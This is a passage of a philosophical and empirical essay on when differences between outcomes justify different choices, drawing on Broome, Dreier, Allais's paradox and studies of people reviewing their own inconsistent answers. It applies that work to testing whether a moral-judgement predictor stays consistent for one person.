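Broome was arguing against a view he calls moderate Humeanism, after David Hume. As *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) explains, a Humean thinks that no preference is irrational on its own, even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as Maurice's original circle. Broome argues that this position is unstable. If people may prefer anything to anything, Maurice may prefer Hᵣ to Hₘ, and any other combination of preferences can be defended in the same way.

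Similarly, Ana's tester wants to let her care about whatever she likes, but also wants some changes to be irrelevant to her.

Broome suggests two rules for deciding which differences matter. The first counts two outcomes as the same unless the difference between them makes it rational to prefer one. The second lets Maurice distinguish as many outcomes as he likes but requires him to be indifferent between two of them unless their difference makes a preference rational. If turning down the mountains gives Maurice no good reason to prefer Hᵣ to Hₘ, they are a single outcome under the first rule, and he must be indifferent between them under the second. His preferences are then circular again under either rule. The second rule is closer to how an invariance set works, because a tester can admit that Tuesday and Wednesday are different days and still require the same verdict.

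Both rules use an outside standard of rationality to settle which differences are relevant. This works well for the day of the week, which almost nobody would defend as a reason for killing a deer, but badly for the act-omission distinction, which Spranca and colleagues rejected and Warren Quinn defended. A tester who used Broome's rule would first have to decide who was right. If the tester sided with Spranca and colleagues, a predictor that represented Ana perfectly would fail.

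It is also not entirely clear how demanding the standard is. Baccelli and Mongin distinguish a thin sense of "rational", in which a preference only has to fit with a person's other attitudes, from a thick sense, in which those attitudes also need a justification. Maurice only has to dislike being a coward to meet the thin standard, but under the thick one we would have to ask whether refusing to climb a mountain really is cowardly and, if so, whether that is a good reason to go. José Luis Bermúdez reads Broome as meaning the thick sense, and objects that it is hard to find an independent basis for it.

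The thin sense leaves more to Ana, but it can be too permissive. James Dreier pointed out that an observer can always make someone's preferences look rational by inventing an unusual extra preference for them. Maurice, for example, may never have thought about cowardice. If he hadn't noticed that his choices went in a circle, he made a mistake, even though someone else could have made the same choices for a good reason.

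### Asking about a choice that can't happen

Dreier's remedy leaves the decision to Maurice but requires him to answer a further question. The ranking Hᵣ > R > M > Hₘ covers his three original choices, but it also implies that he prefers Hᵣ to M, so he would rather be at home having turned down Rome than be mountaineering. Maurice can never face this choice, because if mountaineering were available, staying at home would mean turning it down. He can still imagine it, and if he says he would rather be mountaineering, splitting "home" in two hasn't made his preferences consistent.

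Baccelli and Mongin discuss a general rule that Lara Buchak extracted from Dreier's work, that outcomes are different if and only if the person prefers one to the other. They think it is the best of the available rules, but point out that it raises two separate questions: whether the person can tell the outcomes apart as the theorist does, and whether she ranks them as the theorist expects. Ana may see that the friend is waiting in one version and ready in the other, yet not care about the difference.

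The tester must not use the predictor's conflicting verdicts, or Ana's own, to decide whether she has a preference between the outcomes. If answering differently proved that she had one, no inconsistency would ever count as a mistake. Dreier's question avoids this problem because it is about a preference that Maurice hasn't already expressed.

Mamou uses two more holidaymakers to argue that the question can still give the wrong result. The first, Mauricette, makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home, so she chooses home over Rome. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, but she fails Dreier's test because she has no special feelings about turning down the mountains and, as far as we know,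 would rather ski than be at home in any circumstances.

She fails because the test splits the wrong outcome. Her reason concerns Rome, so the outcomes to separate are Rₘ (Rome after turning down the mountains) and Rₕ (Rome after turning down home). Her choices then become:

Rₘ > M > H > Rₕ

This implies that she would rather be in Rome, having turned down the mountains, than be at home. The tester can ask her about that, and if she agrees, she has passed a version of the test that fits her reason. Mamou anticipates a similar amendment but objects that a person would have to check all her potential preferences of this kind before she could claim to be rational. There is much less to check if she first says which difference matters, because the tester then need only ask about the consequences of that one.

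Mamou's other character, Alanis, is like Mauricette, except that she prefers Hᵣ to M. She loves skiing, but not as much as the relief of having escaped homesickness in Rome. She passes Dreier's original test even though her choices have nothing to do with cowardice. A tester who stopped there might write "it matters to Alanis whether she has turned down something daring" and would then get other cases wrong. For instance, Alanis would feel no shame about choosing to stay at home over white-water rafting. One imaginary choice can support a proposed reason, but the tester needs a different kind of case to find out whether it is the real reason.

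### Cake and a rule that can fail

A third proposal, which Buchak took from Philip Pettit, treats two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in some property that the person wants or wants to avoid. The person still decides which differences matter, but through her motives rather than a list of her preferences. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this is a separate rule, since the properties someone cares about are the reasons for her preferences, and both rules should lead to the same description. But properties have an advantage for a tester, because the same property can appear in many cases, including ones the person hasn't seen.

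An example from the economist Amartya Sen shows how this helps. A guest who can have a small or a medium slice of cake takes the small one. When her host adds a large slice, she takes the medium one. Her choices break the contraction property, which says that someone who chooses an option from a larger set should also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. The property therefore requires the guest, who chose the medium slice from three, to choose it from the original two as well.

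The obvious explanation is politeness, since she never takes the largest slice. A defender of the contraction property could describe each slice along with everything left on the plate, so that "medium slice, leaving the small one" and "medium slice, leaving the small and large ones" are different outcomes. The two sets then share no outcomes, so the property can't fail. Baccelli and Mongin complain that a redescription like this saves a principle only trivially. They want the surprising choices to follow from the principle once the case is properly redescribed, not merely to be consistent with it.

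Baccelli and Mongin credit Neumann with a second redescription, which identifies each slice only by its rank. The guest chooses first between "second-largest" and "largest", and then between "smallest", "second-largest" and "largest". Baccelli and Mongin seem to be mistaken in saying that this too leaves nothing to compare, because both labels in the first choice reappear in the second. The guest takes the second-largest slice each time. If she chooses it from three, the contraction property now requires her to choose it from two. This means switching from medium to small, which the property had seemed to forbid.

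Two decisions can thus be the same even when the physical options differ, if the person has a rule that treats them alike. Her rule also implies that she should take the large slice if the host adds an extra-large one. If she takes the extra-large one instead, politeness wasn't her reason or wasn't her only one.

Baccelli and Mongin also describe a formal treatment of such rules by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura. For any set of options S, f(S) is the set of options that a norm forbids, and the person must choose from the rest. Baccelli and Mongin adapt the contraction property to this framework. Suppose every option the norm permits in S is also permitted in S′. If the person chooses y from S′, and y is permitted in S, she must also choose y from S.

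The guest passes the test, because politeness forbids taking the medium slice when it is the larger of two. But suppose she takes the medium slice from a plate of four and the small slice from a plate of three. Politeness permits the medium slice both times, so it can't explain why she switched. If she has no other reason, the tester has found an inconsistency without denying that manners matter.

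This method doesn't specify who writes f. If the tester writes it, the guest might have to follow manners she doesn't accept. For Ana's predictor, f should contain only norms that Ana endorses.

### Choosing the description before judging the decision

Mamou rejects Broome's argument against moderate Humeans for a different reason. Decision theory, Mamou says, tests whether someone's preferences are consistent under a description of their options, on the assumption that the description includes everything they care about. Maurice can describe his options with three outcomes or with four, but he can't claim that both descriptions are complete. His preferences are irrational if the three-outcome description is complete, and consistent if the four-outcome one is. The theory doesn't determine which description is right, so in Mamou's view it is a mistake to blame moderate Humeans for failing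 to get that answer from it.

Mamou accepts that this defence of decision theory leaves much of the difficult question unanswered, and calls for a separate theory of how to describe decisions. The separation is useful because if Maurice can change the description while someone is judging his choices, we can't tell whether he made a bad decision or started with a bad description. A tester who revises Ana's invariance set while reading the predictor's answers has the same problem, since each flag could come from an error in the predictor or in the set.

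A more flexible theory doesn't remove the need to choose a description. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, the value of an option is the average value of the ways it could turn out, weighted by their probabilities. If C means that Maurice looks like a coward, the value of staying at home is:

V(H) = P(C | H) × V(H and C) + P(not C | H) × V(H and not C)

Suppose that staying at home is worth 10 to Maurice without the cowardice and 2 with it, and he thinks each equally likely. Plain "home" is then worth 6, and this value no longer depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Mamou argues that the emptiness problem remains, because Maurice can still say that he was never considering plain "home". When he compared home with mountaineering, the "home" he rejected was the outcome worth 2.

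The formula does show what can happen when a test leaves out a relevant feature. Someone who reads only that Maurice "stayed at home" has to guess whether he was avoiding anything, and may base their judgement on an average of the possibilities. If the next version mentions the mountains, their verdict may change because their guess has changed.

### Agamemnon's two descriptions

Maurice's two ways of staying at home occur in different situations. Some philosophers go further and defend having different attitudes to the same act. Bermúdez argues that some framing effects are rational. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who has to sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon can see the sacrifice as murder or as his duty. He might prefer abandoning the war to murdering his daughter, and prefer doing his duty to abandoning the war, while knowing that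 the murder and the duty are the same killing.

Agamemnon can't use Maurice's defence. Hᵣ and Hₘ differ in what Maurice turned down, but "murder" and "duty" both describe what Agamemnon would do to his daughter that day. His defence has to be that each description draws attention to real reasons and neither covers them all. That is plausible, and it suggests that Ana may need to think about a difficult case under several descriptions before her judgement of it counts as considered.

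But it doesn't follow that a predictor may give a different verdict for each description. Agamemnon's reasons against killing his daughter remain when he calls the killing his duty, and he has to decide once whether to do it. Perhaps no neutral description exists, and listing all the reasons together won't tell him how to weigh them. If so, he may be unable to reach a considered judgement, and his case doesn't belong in the test. The tester can include both descriptions in every version of the question and fairly flag the predictor if its verdict still depends on which one comes last.

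### Regret has to apply everywhere

Maurice could also cheat by applying a genuine distinction only where it helps him. Baccelli and Mongin find this fault in a popular defence of choices that the economist Allais described in 1953. Imagine drawing one ball from an urn of 100, for prizes in millions of francs:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: option A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
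| First choice: option B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice: option C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice: option D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose A, which is certain to pay, and then D. According to expected utility theory, this is inconsistent. Balls 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you take within each choice, so they shouldn't affect your decision, and the two choices are identical on the other eleven balls. In both, you should prefer the safer option only if:

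0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0)

where u is the value you place on each prize.

The defence is that winning nothing on ball 11 is a different outcome in each choice. Someone who took B gave up a certain 100 million and will regret it bitterly, whereas someone who took D would probably have won nothing anyway. If "nothing, with regret" and "nothing, without regret" are different outcomes, the two choices are no longer identical on those eleven balls, so nobody has broken the rule.

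Baccelli and Mongin object that this counts regret in only one place. If you take A and draw ball 5, you miss out on 500 million, and you might regret that too. They conclude from worked-out theories of regret and disappointment that a version that counts regret everywhere can preserve the rule or produce Allais's choices, but not both.

A simple form of regret shows how this can happen. Suppose you only regret what the same ball would have paid if you had taken the other option. On ball 11, both B and D pay nothing when you could have had 100. On balls 1 to 10, both A and C pay 100 when you could have had 500. On the other balls, you have nothing to regret. Your regrets are the same in both choices, so they give you no reason to choose A and then D.

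Wolfgang Schwarz would keep the simple expected-utility rule and constrain the values that people assign to outcomes. He reports Baccelli and Mongin's view that models of regret built this way would be "utterly unpractical", and accepts that they may be right. The idea is easier to apply to Ana's deer. The tester can let her count ordering a death as worse than allowing one, but require the strength of her objection (k) to stay roughly the same across similar deer. If the predictor needs a different k for every case, it probably isn't representing an objection.

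### Holding Ana to a distinction

A tester can let Ana decide which differences matter without letting her, or a developer speaking for her, excuse every inconsistency in the predictor's answers. She should say which differences matter before anyone sees those answers, and she should give a reason, not just name an edit. "It matters whether I turned down the mountains" applies to only one holiday, but the tester can also use "it matters whether I was a coward" to work out what to expect when someone offers her a rafting trip.

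The tester can then apply Ana's reason to new cases. Some should put the feature she named in an unfamiliar setting, and others should remove it from the original case and change nothing else. If Ana says that ordering a death is worse than allowing one, her verdicts should differ in the first group only in the direction she said, and not at all in the second. The day of the week would soon fail this test, because even if a developer declared in advance that Tuesdays mattered, Ana would have to accept that they matter for the nurse as well as for the deer.

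She should also accept the distinction when it counts against people she likes. If ordering a death is worse than allowing one, it is still worse when her sister gives the order and a stranger stands by. Someone who invokes the distinction only to excuse people she likes is probably responding to who they are. But the tester shouldn't expect the distinction to decide every case. When the deer is in enough pain, Ana may order its death and still think that having to give the order is a reason against doing so. It is useful to ask whether she thinks this counts at all, and if she says it doesn't, she needs to explain what has changed.

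Ana may notice a distinction only after a flag draws her attention to it, as many of Cushman and colleagues' participants might have done if someone had suggested the right reason. If she weren't allowed to add it, her invariance set would still contain an error. She can add it for future tests, but the case that prompted it can't also be evidence for it, so the tester needs new cases where the distinction could fail.

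## The Cornell retirement study: asking people about their own inconsistencies

A tester could find out which differences Ana cares about by showing her two of her answers that conflict and asking her about the conflict. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) did this with 596 students at Cornell University in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. Each student answered questions about saving for retirement, saw where their answers conflicted, decided whether the conflict was a mistake and gave a reason. The same method can be used for questions about injured deer.

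Financial advisers need to know how much risk a client wants to take, and economists usually infer this from choices between gambles. Benjamin and colleagues suspected that many of these choices are mistakes, so they wanted to know what people would choose after a second look. They assumed that these revised choices would be closer to what people would want after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning, which is close to a considered judgement. Their paper seems to have remained a working paper, last revised in 2021, in a series that doesn't use peer review.

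### One gamble drawn in two ways

The students imagined how much money they would have to spend each year from the age of 65. In one pair of questions, they chose between two plans that both start with a risky investment, which is equally likely to do well or badly. If it does badly, both plans lead to a 50-50 gamble between $108,000 and $52,000 a year. If it does well, the cautious plan pays $150,000 for certain, while the riskier plan leads to a 50-50 gamble between $225,000 and $108,000. (These amounts are one of ten sets that the study used.)

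One version of the question drew the two stages as a branching tree. The other gave only the overall chances:

| Yearly income | Cautious plan | Riskier plan |
|---|---|---|
| $225,000 | – | 25% |
| $150,000 | 50% | – |
| $108,000 | 25% | 50% |
| $52,000 | 25% | 25% |

Multiplying the chances at each stage shows that the versions match. For example, the riskier plan pays $108,000 if the investment does badly and the next gamble goes well, or the other way round. Each of these outcomes has a 25% chance, so the total chance of getting $108,000 is 50%.

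Expected utility theory therefore requires the same choice in both versions, a principle economists call the reduction of compound lotteries. But among the students who returned for a second session, 25% chose one of the plans when they saw two stages and 43% chose it when they saw a single stage.

Kimball explains in *Dan Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball*, a blog post about the paper, that grouping or separating risks made "an idiosyncratic difference" to people's choices but little detectable difference to how much risk they accepted overall. A transformation can therefore look harmless in a group average even when individuals change their answers in both directions.

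Benjamin and colleagues presented the choices in seven formats, ordered so that each neighbouring pair tested one principle. They wanted principles simple enough for a student to judge their appeal without an explanation, because explaining a principle tends to suggest that people ought to agree with it.

### What the students saw

After a student had made 37 choices, a computer looked for pairs of answers that broke one of the principles. Each pair then went through these steps:

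1. The screen showed both answers and stated that the student had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another.
2. The student decided whether the situations were "different enough that it makes sense to have different choices" or whether the choices should be the same.
3. If she said that it made sense to have different choices, she gave a reason, and the computer moved on to the next pair.
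4. If she said that they should be the same, she picked the answer that better represented her preference. She could also change her mind and keep both answers, or reverse both.
5. If she changed anything, she saw what her new answers would look like, confirmed them and gave a reason.

The study mixed these with placebo pairs, a random quarter of the pairs in which the student's answers already agreed. The student went through the same steps for the placebo pairs, except that she read on the screen that she had made the same choice twice.

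The students also had a chance to fix circular preferences like Maurice's. The computer listed the options and asked them to rank them or tick a box to decline. Each student then went through all the remaining conflicts again. Two to four weeks later, 237 students came back and repeated the experiment, usually with different amounts of money. Over the two visits, a returning student reviewed about 17 conflicting pairs and 21 placebos.

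### How much the answers changed

The returning students revised 46.0% of the conflicting pairs so that their answers agreed, and they changed only 1.9% of the placebos. Over the two visits, the share of possible inconsistencies that actually occurred fell from 22.4% to 8.4%:

| What differed between the two versions | First answers, first visit | Final answers, second visit |
|---|---|---|
| A choice shown alone, or with the rest of the plan greyed out | 12.9% | 3.8% |
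| A choice at a point already reached, or at one that might never be reached | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Later choices made separately, or as part of a plan that includes the first choice | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| A plan built step by step, or picked from a pair of complete plans | 24.1% | 11.0% |
| Complete plans, or the two-stage gambles they amount to | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| A two-stage gamble, or its one-stage equivalent | 26.1% | 8.9% |
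| All pairs | 22.4% | 8.4% |

The improvement partly wore off between visits, with the overall rate rising from 11.0% at the end of the first visit to 15.1% at the start of the second. By the end, about a third of the students had no inconsistencies at all, while 15% still had more than five. Circular preferences fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%.

The third row, which Benjamin and colleagues call the irrelevance of counterfactual choices, is the exception. In one version, the student decides how much risk to take at the age of 50, with the earlier options greyed out. In the other, she makes the same decision as part of a complete plan, in which she may have just turned down a safe investment. Maurice would probably say that turning down the investment matters, since he thinks staying at home is different when he has turned down the mountains.

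Benjamin and colleagues suggest that for some people it does matter, perhaps because they compare what they might win with the safe income they gave up. They tested one theory of this kind, which predicts that people take more risk after turning down a guaranteed payment. Roughly as many students became more cautious as became more willing to take risks, so the theory can't explain most of the conflicts.

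The students' reasons don't suggest a special conviction about this principle either. When they kept different answers on it, 55.9% said the situations differed, about the same as the average for all six principles. Among all 596 students, the rate of conflicting answers on this principle also rose during the first visit, from 12.5% to 15.0%. Some of the new conflicts may be side effects of other revisions, because a student who changed her complete plan to match one set of answers could make it conflict with another. We can't tell from a rate for the whole group whether Ana would care about a safe option she had turned down.

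### A ruling and a reason for each pair

Frisch asked a simpler version of the same question, but her reported results give only a range for the share of false alarms. Benjamin and colleagues asked students the question about specific conflicts in their own answers, so we can get closer to a single figure.

The returning students left 54% of the conflicting pairs unresolved. For 56.8% of these, they said the situations were different, and for 24.9%, they said some of the options were equally good. So out of every 100 conflicts, students resolved about 46, left 31 because they thought the difference mattered, and left 13 because they were indifferent. They left the other 10 because they were unsure or confused, wanted to please the experimenters, or had some other reason.

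If a predictor copied the students' first answers, at least 31 of every 100 flags would be false alarms by the students' own account. Including the pairs where they were indifferent raises the figure to 44. These estimates are rough, because a pair that a student declined to change could come up again and be counted more than once.

The procedure would be more useful for Ana than a percentage, because it gives the tester something to write down about each pair:

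| What Ana decides | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| The answers should match, and one was a slip | The change is irrelevant here, and the predictor should give the answer she picked |
| The answers should match, and the questions changed her mind | The change is irrelevant here, but her new verdict needs checking on another day |
| The situations differ | The change may matter, and she should say whether it can push her verdict in only one direction |
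| Both options are equally good | No ruling, because a changed answer shows nothing |
| She doesn't know, or is confused | No ruling until she has had the case explained again |

In the second column, Ana also says which answer she wants to keep when she agrees that two should match. Frisch's question did not settle this. Each ruling still covers only the pair she has seen, and extending it to other cases takes further work.

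Placebo pairs can also produce rulings, but only if the tester asks whether the difference matters at all. Otherwise Ana, who might both order the death of a deer in agony and let her friend kill it, would just say that her answers should match.

### Pressure to agree

People in experiments often try to work out what the experimenter wants and then do it, which psychologists call a demand effect. A screen that shows people a conflict in their answers is a strong hint about what the experimenter wants. Benjamin and colleagues tried to weaken this hint by letting students keep or reverse both answers, and by including the placebos.

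The placebos show that the students didn't change their answers just because they were asked about them. But a placebo screen reported no conflict, so a student eager to please had nothing to fix. So we can't use the 1.9% to work out how many of the 46.0% were revisions by students who felt caught out.

Benjamin and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They regret using the word "but", which suggests a mistake, and recommend "and". They also gave matching options the same letters in both versions, which hinted that the answers should match. After revising an answer, students said only 0.6% of the time that they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, but people who want to please an experimenter may not admit it.

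A stricter check would test whether people agree even when they shouldn't. Benjamin and colleagues suggest putting the same label on options that are not equivalent, or asking people whether they want to change a revised answer back. For Ana, the tester could include a pair in which the nurse gives her patient a large dose of morphine in one version and a glass of water in the other. If Ana condemns only the morphine, but decides after seeing both answers that they should match, she is probably going along with the questions.

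Because the hint pushes Ana towards matching answers, a ruling that keeps them different deserves more trust than one that makes them match. A distinction she defends despite the hint is more likely to be her own than one she gives up at the first prompt.

Fatigue can work in the opposite direction. Students who said that the situations differed had one more question to answer, while those who said that the answers should match had up to three more steps, so anyone who wanted to go home had a reason to say that the situations differed. The placebo results are reassuring, since students seem to have taken the longer route nearly every time. But the first visit took about an hour, and some of those who refused to rank their options complained of being tired.

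### Asking for the principle first

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which principles they accepted and then showed them gambles. The 110 participants were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and their earnings depended on their answers.

Each principle appeared as a rule that could make a choice on the participant's behalf. Under the transitivity rule, for example, a participant who picked A over B and B over C would have A picked over C for them. Coloured circles stood for the gambles, so participants didn't know what A, B and C would be. They could accept the rule or make the choice themselves. About 85% accepted each of the six standard rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of every rule, such as one that would pick C over A, and only about 11% accepted those.

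The participants then made 33 choices that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to provoke violations. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not accepted it, which is not a reliable difference. Sincerely accepting a rule apparently didn't help people follow it.

Finally, participants saw each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone:

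| Response to a conflict | Standard rules | Opposite rules |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Did both, or made changes that still broke the rule | 3% | 11% |

The right-hand column is a useful measure of how suggestible people are. Nielsen and Rehbeck designed the opposite rules to be unappealing, yet participants resolved a fifth of those conflicts by following the rules. These participants had already accepted an opposite rule, so they may have been more confused than most.

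An online version with 500 participants gave more worrying results. It tested the independence axiom, which says that someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it when the same third gamble might replace either of them. 75% of people accepted this rule, against 25% for its opposite. But when people had accepted a rule and broken it, they changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, whether the rule was the axiom or its opposite. A tester who looked only at the revisions could not have told a sensible principle from its reverse. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute the weaker online results partly to lower attention and understanding.

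Revising a choice to fit a principle does not necessarily show careful thought, either. The online participants also took a test of whether they could resist an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. People with below-average scores changed their gambles to fit the independence axiom 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. People with above-average scores changed their gambles about as often as they dropped the axiom.

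Participants left more than a third of their conflicts with standard rules unresolved. Some may have believed in the rule and wanted an exception, but others were probably tired. They left 31% of conflicts alone the first time a given rule came up and 40% the last time, a difference that could be due to chance. When keeping a choice for yourself cost a dollar, people accepted more rules and so had more conflicts to review, and the share they left alone rose from 33% to 65%. Nielsen and Rehbeck left out placebo pairs because these would have made a tiring task longer.

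Nielsen and Rehbeck argue that asking for principles first reduces embarrassment. If Ana has already chosen a rule, the tester can remind her of her own advice instead of correcting her. Benjamin and colleagues worry that a rule can be misleadingly appealing when people see it on its own, because the reasons for breaking it, such as possible regret, only become obvious in a particular case.

Earlier researchers had tried to balance the pressure by giving people arguments on both sides. As Benjamin and colleagues recount, participants in a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found the argument against the independence axiom more convincing, even on a problem where most of them had chosen consistently with it.

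For moral questions, it seems better to begin with cases rather than principles. Ana could easily accept "wording should never affect a moral judgement" before thinking about what a speaker's choice of words might reveal. She might also fail to mention the difference between means and side effects, as most of Cushman and colleagues' participants did. A tester who started from her principles would then never ask about it. Once she has reviewed some of her own answers, the tester can ask what principle she was following and let her reject it if she doesn't like what it implies.

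### Finding a judgement or creating one

In 45.7% of revisions, students said they had made a mistake. In another 38.4%, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take both as support for the principle, because they think the second group came to understand their preferences better. But these students may have had no preference to discover until the procedure created one.

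This would not necessarily disqualify the result, since reflection may well produce a view that wasn't there before. But it is a problem if a slightly different procedure would have produced a different view. For example, Ana might keep whichever answer she happened to give first, as the more thoughtful students did in LeBoeuf and Shafir's study.

The second visit provides some evidence about this. The students' final answers agreed across visits 72.2% of the time, compared with 68.1% for their initial answers. Among students who saw the same amounts of money both times, agreement was 77.7% for final answers and 72.5% for initial ones. If the students had only been making their answers consistent with one another, they could have settled on different answers at each visit.

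This change is encouraging but small. Even when the amounts were identical, more than a fifth of the final answers differed between visits. By the earlier formula for the noise floor, each final answer would differ from the student's usual one about 13% of the time, compared with about 16% before any revision. Reviewed answers are still noisy, so the tester should ask for them more than once.

Benjamin and colleagues looked for a version of the question that drew out the answer people eventually settled on, but found none, so their study gives a tester no single version to use in place of the review. The researchers were surprised that students didn't tend to revise towards their answers in the simpler formats. This is a reason not to assume that the plainest description of a case reveals Ana's real view.

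There is also no proof that reviewed answers are better. Benjamin and colleagues compare their assumption to a known problem in economics, where removing some flaws while others remain can make the result worse. A student who notices that two gambles are equivalent, but still misunderstands both, could switch to the wrong answer. The researchers suggest checking whether people's later real-world decisions match their revised choices, but they had no data on this.

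### What would change for moral cases

A student who doubted that the two retirement gambles were equivalent could check by multiplying the chances, but no calculation will show Ana that ordering a death is equivalent to allowing one. The tester therefore shouldn't tell her that her answers conflict, because she has to decide whether they do. It would be fairer to show her both answers and, as with Evan and Dennis, ask an open question before suggesting any reasons.

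Ana may also mind seeming unprincipled more than seeming bad at arithmetic. That could make her too willing to change her answers so that they match, or to invent a distinction that excuses the difference.

The most serious difficulty is that seeing two moral cases together can change what people think of them. In *Moral preference reversals*, Justin Landy and colleagues report six studies with 719 participants in total. When people judged the cases separately, they rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few. When they judged the cases side by side, the order reversed, probably because the number of people saved is hard to evaluate alone but easy to compare. The two cases are different problems, so the studies don't show people judging paraphrases inconsistently. But the result means that showing two cases on one screen is not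 a neutral way to ask about either.

Several moral studies have used parts of the Cornell design. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of framing effect by having the same people judge both versions of a case. They argue that comparisons between separate groups can't by themselves show how widespread these effects are. Their *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022) corresponds to the Cornell study's second visit. It investigates whether moral judgements hold steady over time, which they describe as a relatively neglected question.

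If the wording of a case can influence whether Ana condemns the nurse, the wording of the tester's question might also influence whether she thinks a difference is relevant. Some writers have speculated that judgements of relevance are more resistant to framing, and *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (Andow, 2017) reports a series of experiments that tested this. A tester can run a similar check on Ana by asking in one session whether two answers should be the same, and in another whether it is reasonable for them to differ.

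The tester could also show Ana each case by itself again a few weeks after she has compared the pair. If she gives the verdict she chose during the comparison, she will probably stand by it. If she goes back to her original answer, the tester can remind her of the comparison and ask which verdict she prefers. If she keeps switching depending on whether she can see the other case, the tester should leave the case out of the test.

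## Fairness pairs and kidney patients: from single answers to one person's invariance set

Ana's ruling on one pair of cases may not hold for the next, and she can't rule on every pair. In the second kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, five facts about each patient produced 5,760,000 possible comparisons. Participants took an average of 8.5 seconds on each repeated comparison. At that rate, Ana would need more than a year and a half without stopping to answer every comparison once. The tester therefore has to infer most of her rulings from a few. Researchers who build fair algorithms or model how people would allocate kidneys face the same problem.

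### Answers as constraints

In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and others proposed that a fair algorithm should treat similar people similarly. Someone then has to say which people are similar. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019), Ilvento set out a way to approximate one person's whole measure of similarity from a limited number of questions. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tried to learn such measures from people's judgements of criminal defendants.

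Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, ask for less. They don't try to learn a general measure. Their method presents two individuals, A and B, and offers four answers:

- A and B must get the same treatment.
- A must do at least as well as B.
- B must do at least as well as A.
- Their treatment may differ in any way.

These match the three rulings on Ana's transformations, with a separate answer for each direction. None of the answers determines how well A or B should do. Jung and colleagues illustrate this with a remark attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser that the police had treated him unjustly at a protest but not unfairly, because they were hitting everyone else too.

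Each answer becomes an inequality. Let h(A) be the probability that the algorithm gives A a favourable result. If B must do at least as well as A, then

h(A) − h(B) ≤ γ

where γ is the gap that the designer is willing to tolerate. "The same treatment" adds the reverse inequality. Suppose a tennis umpire lets James Blake off for arguing 80% of the time and Serena Williams 50% of the time. If Williams must do at least as well as Blake and γ is 0.1, the gap of 0.3 is 0.2 too large. A second setting, η, limits the average excess over all the pairs, so the algorithm can break a few constraints badly if it keeps the rest.

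The algorithm looks for the most accurate predictions that stay within both limits. It does this by simulating a game between an auditor and a learner:

1. The auditor sets a penalty for breaking each constraint, and raises it when the learner's last model broke that constraint by too much.
2. The learner finds the model with the lowest total of prediction errors and penalties.
3. After many rounds, the algorithm keeps all the learner's models and picks one at random for each prediction.

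Jung and colleagues prove that this comes close to the best possible result if the learner can solve its part of each round. They used a shortcut for that part, and it worked well on their data, settling within about 1,000 rounds.

They also prove that, with enough data, the violations on a random sample of pairs are a good estimate of the violations on pairs nobody has asked about. The guarantee covers only the average size of the violations, so it can't predict what a person would think of one particular new pair. It also depends on random sampling, so a tester who shows Ana only the most interesting pairs can't rely on it.

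### What 43 students asked for

Jung and colleagues tried the method on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had gathered these records to investigate COMPAS, a tool that scores people's risk of reoffending. Each of 43 undergraduates saw 50 random pairs of defendants, described by age, sex, race, criminal record and severity of the charge, and said whether the defendants in each pair should get the same prediction. The algorithm then predicted who would be arrested again within two years, subject to the constraints from one student's answers at a time.

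For some students, the algorithm could remove much of the unfairness they had identified while losing very little accuracy, but for others it did no better than mixing its most accurate model with random guesses. The number of constraints explained only part of this difference. With γ at 0.3, error rates varied by nearly 8 percentage points among students who had each chosen about 16 constraints, within a full range of 32% (no constraints) to 50%.

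Because each student judged a different random sample of pairs, some of this variation may come from the pairs rather than the students. Nobody judged a pair twice, so the study can't distinguish settled views from passing ones. The students could say only whether two defendants should get equal treatment, although the method allows for one-directional answers. If Ana had the same two choices, she would have to say that ordering a death and allowing one "may differ", and the tester could not run the directional test.

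*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) offers more direct evidence that people disagree about what is relevant. Its participants judged whether simulated agents were behaving respectfully, using 12 features between them, such as whether an agent stayed in its own area. One person relied on a single feature, three others used seven each, and only one pair of participants used the same set. On average, two people shared 36% of the features that either of them used. A tester who used someone else's list for Ana would probably get much of it wrong.

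### From two defendants to two descriptions

To adapt the method for Ana, the tester replaces the two defendants with two descriptions, x and t(x). "These two people should be treated alike" becomes "these two descriptions should get the same verdict", written as P(x) = P(t(x)).

*Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022) had already moved from people to text. It asked whether a program that detects toxic comments should treat two sentences alike if they differ only in which demographic group, from a fixed list, they concern. The paper warns that a program that treats these pairs alike may still respond to other changes.

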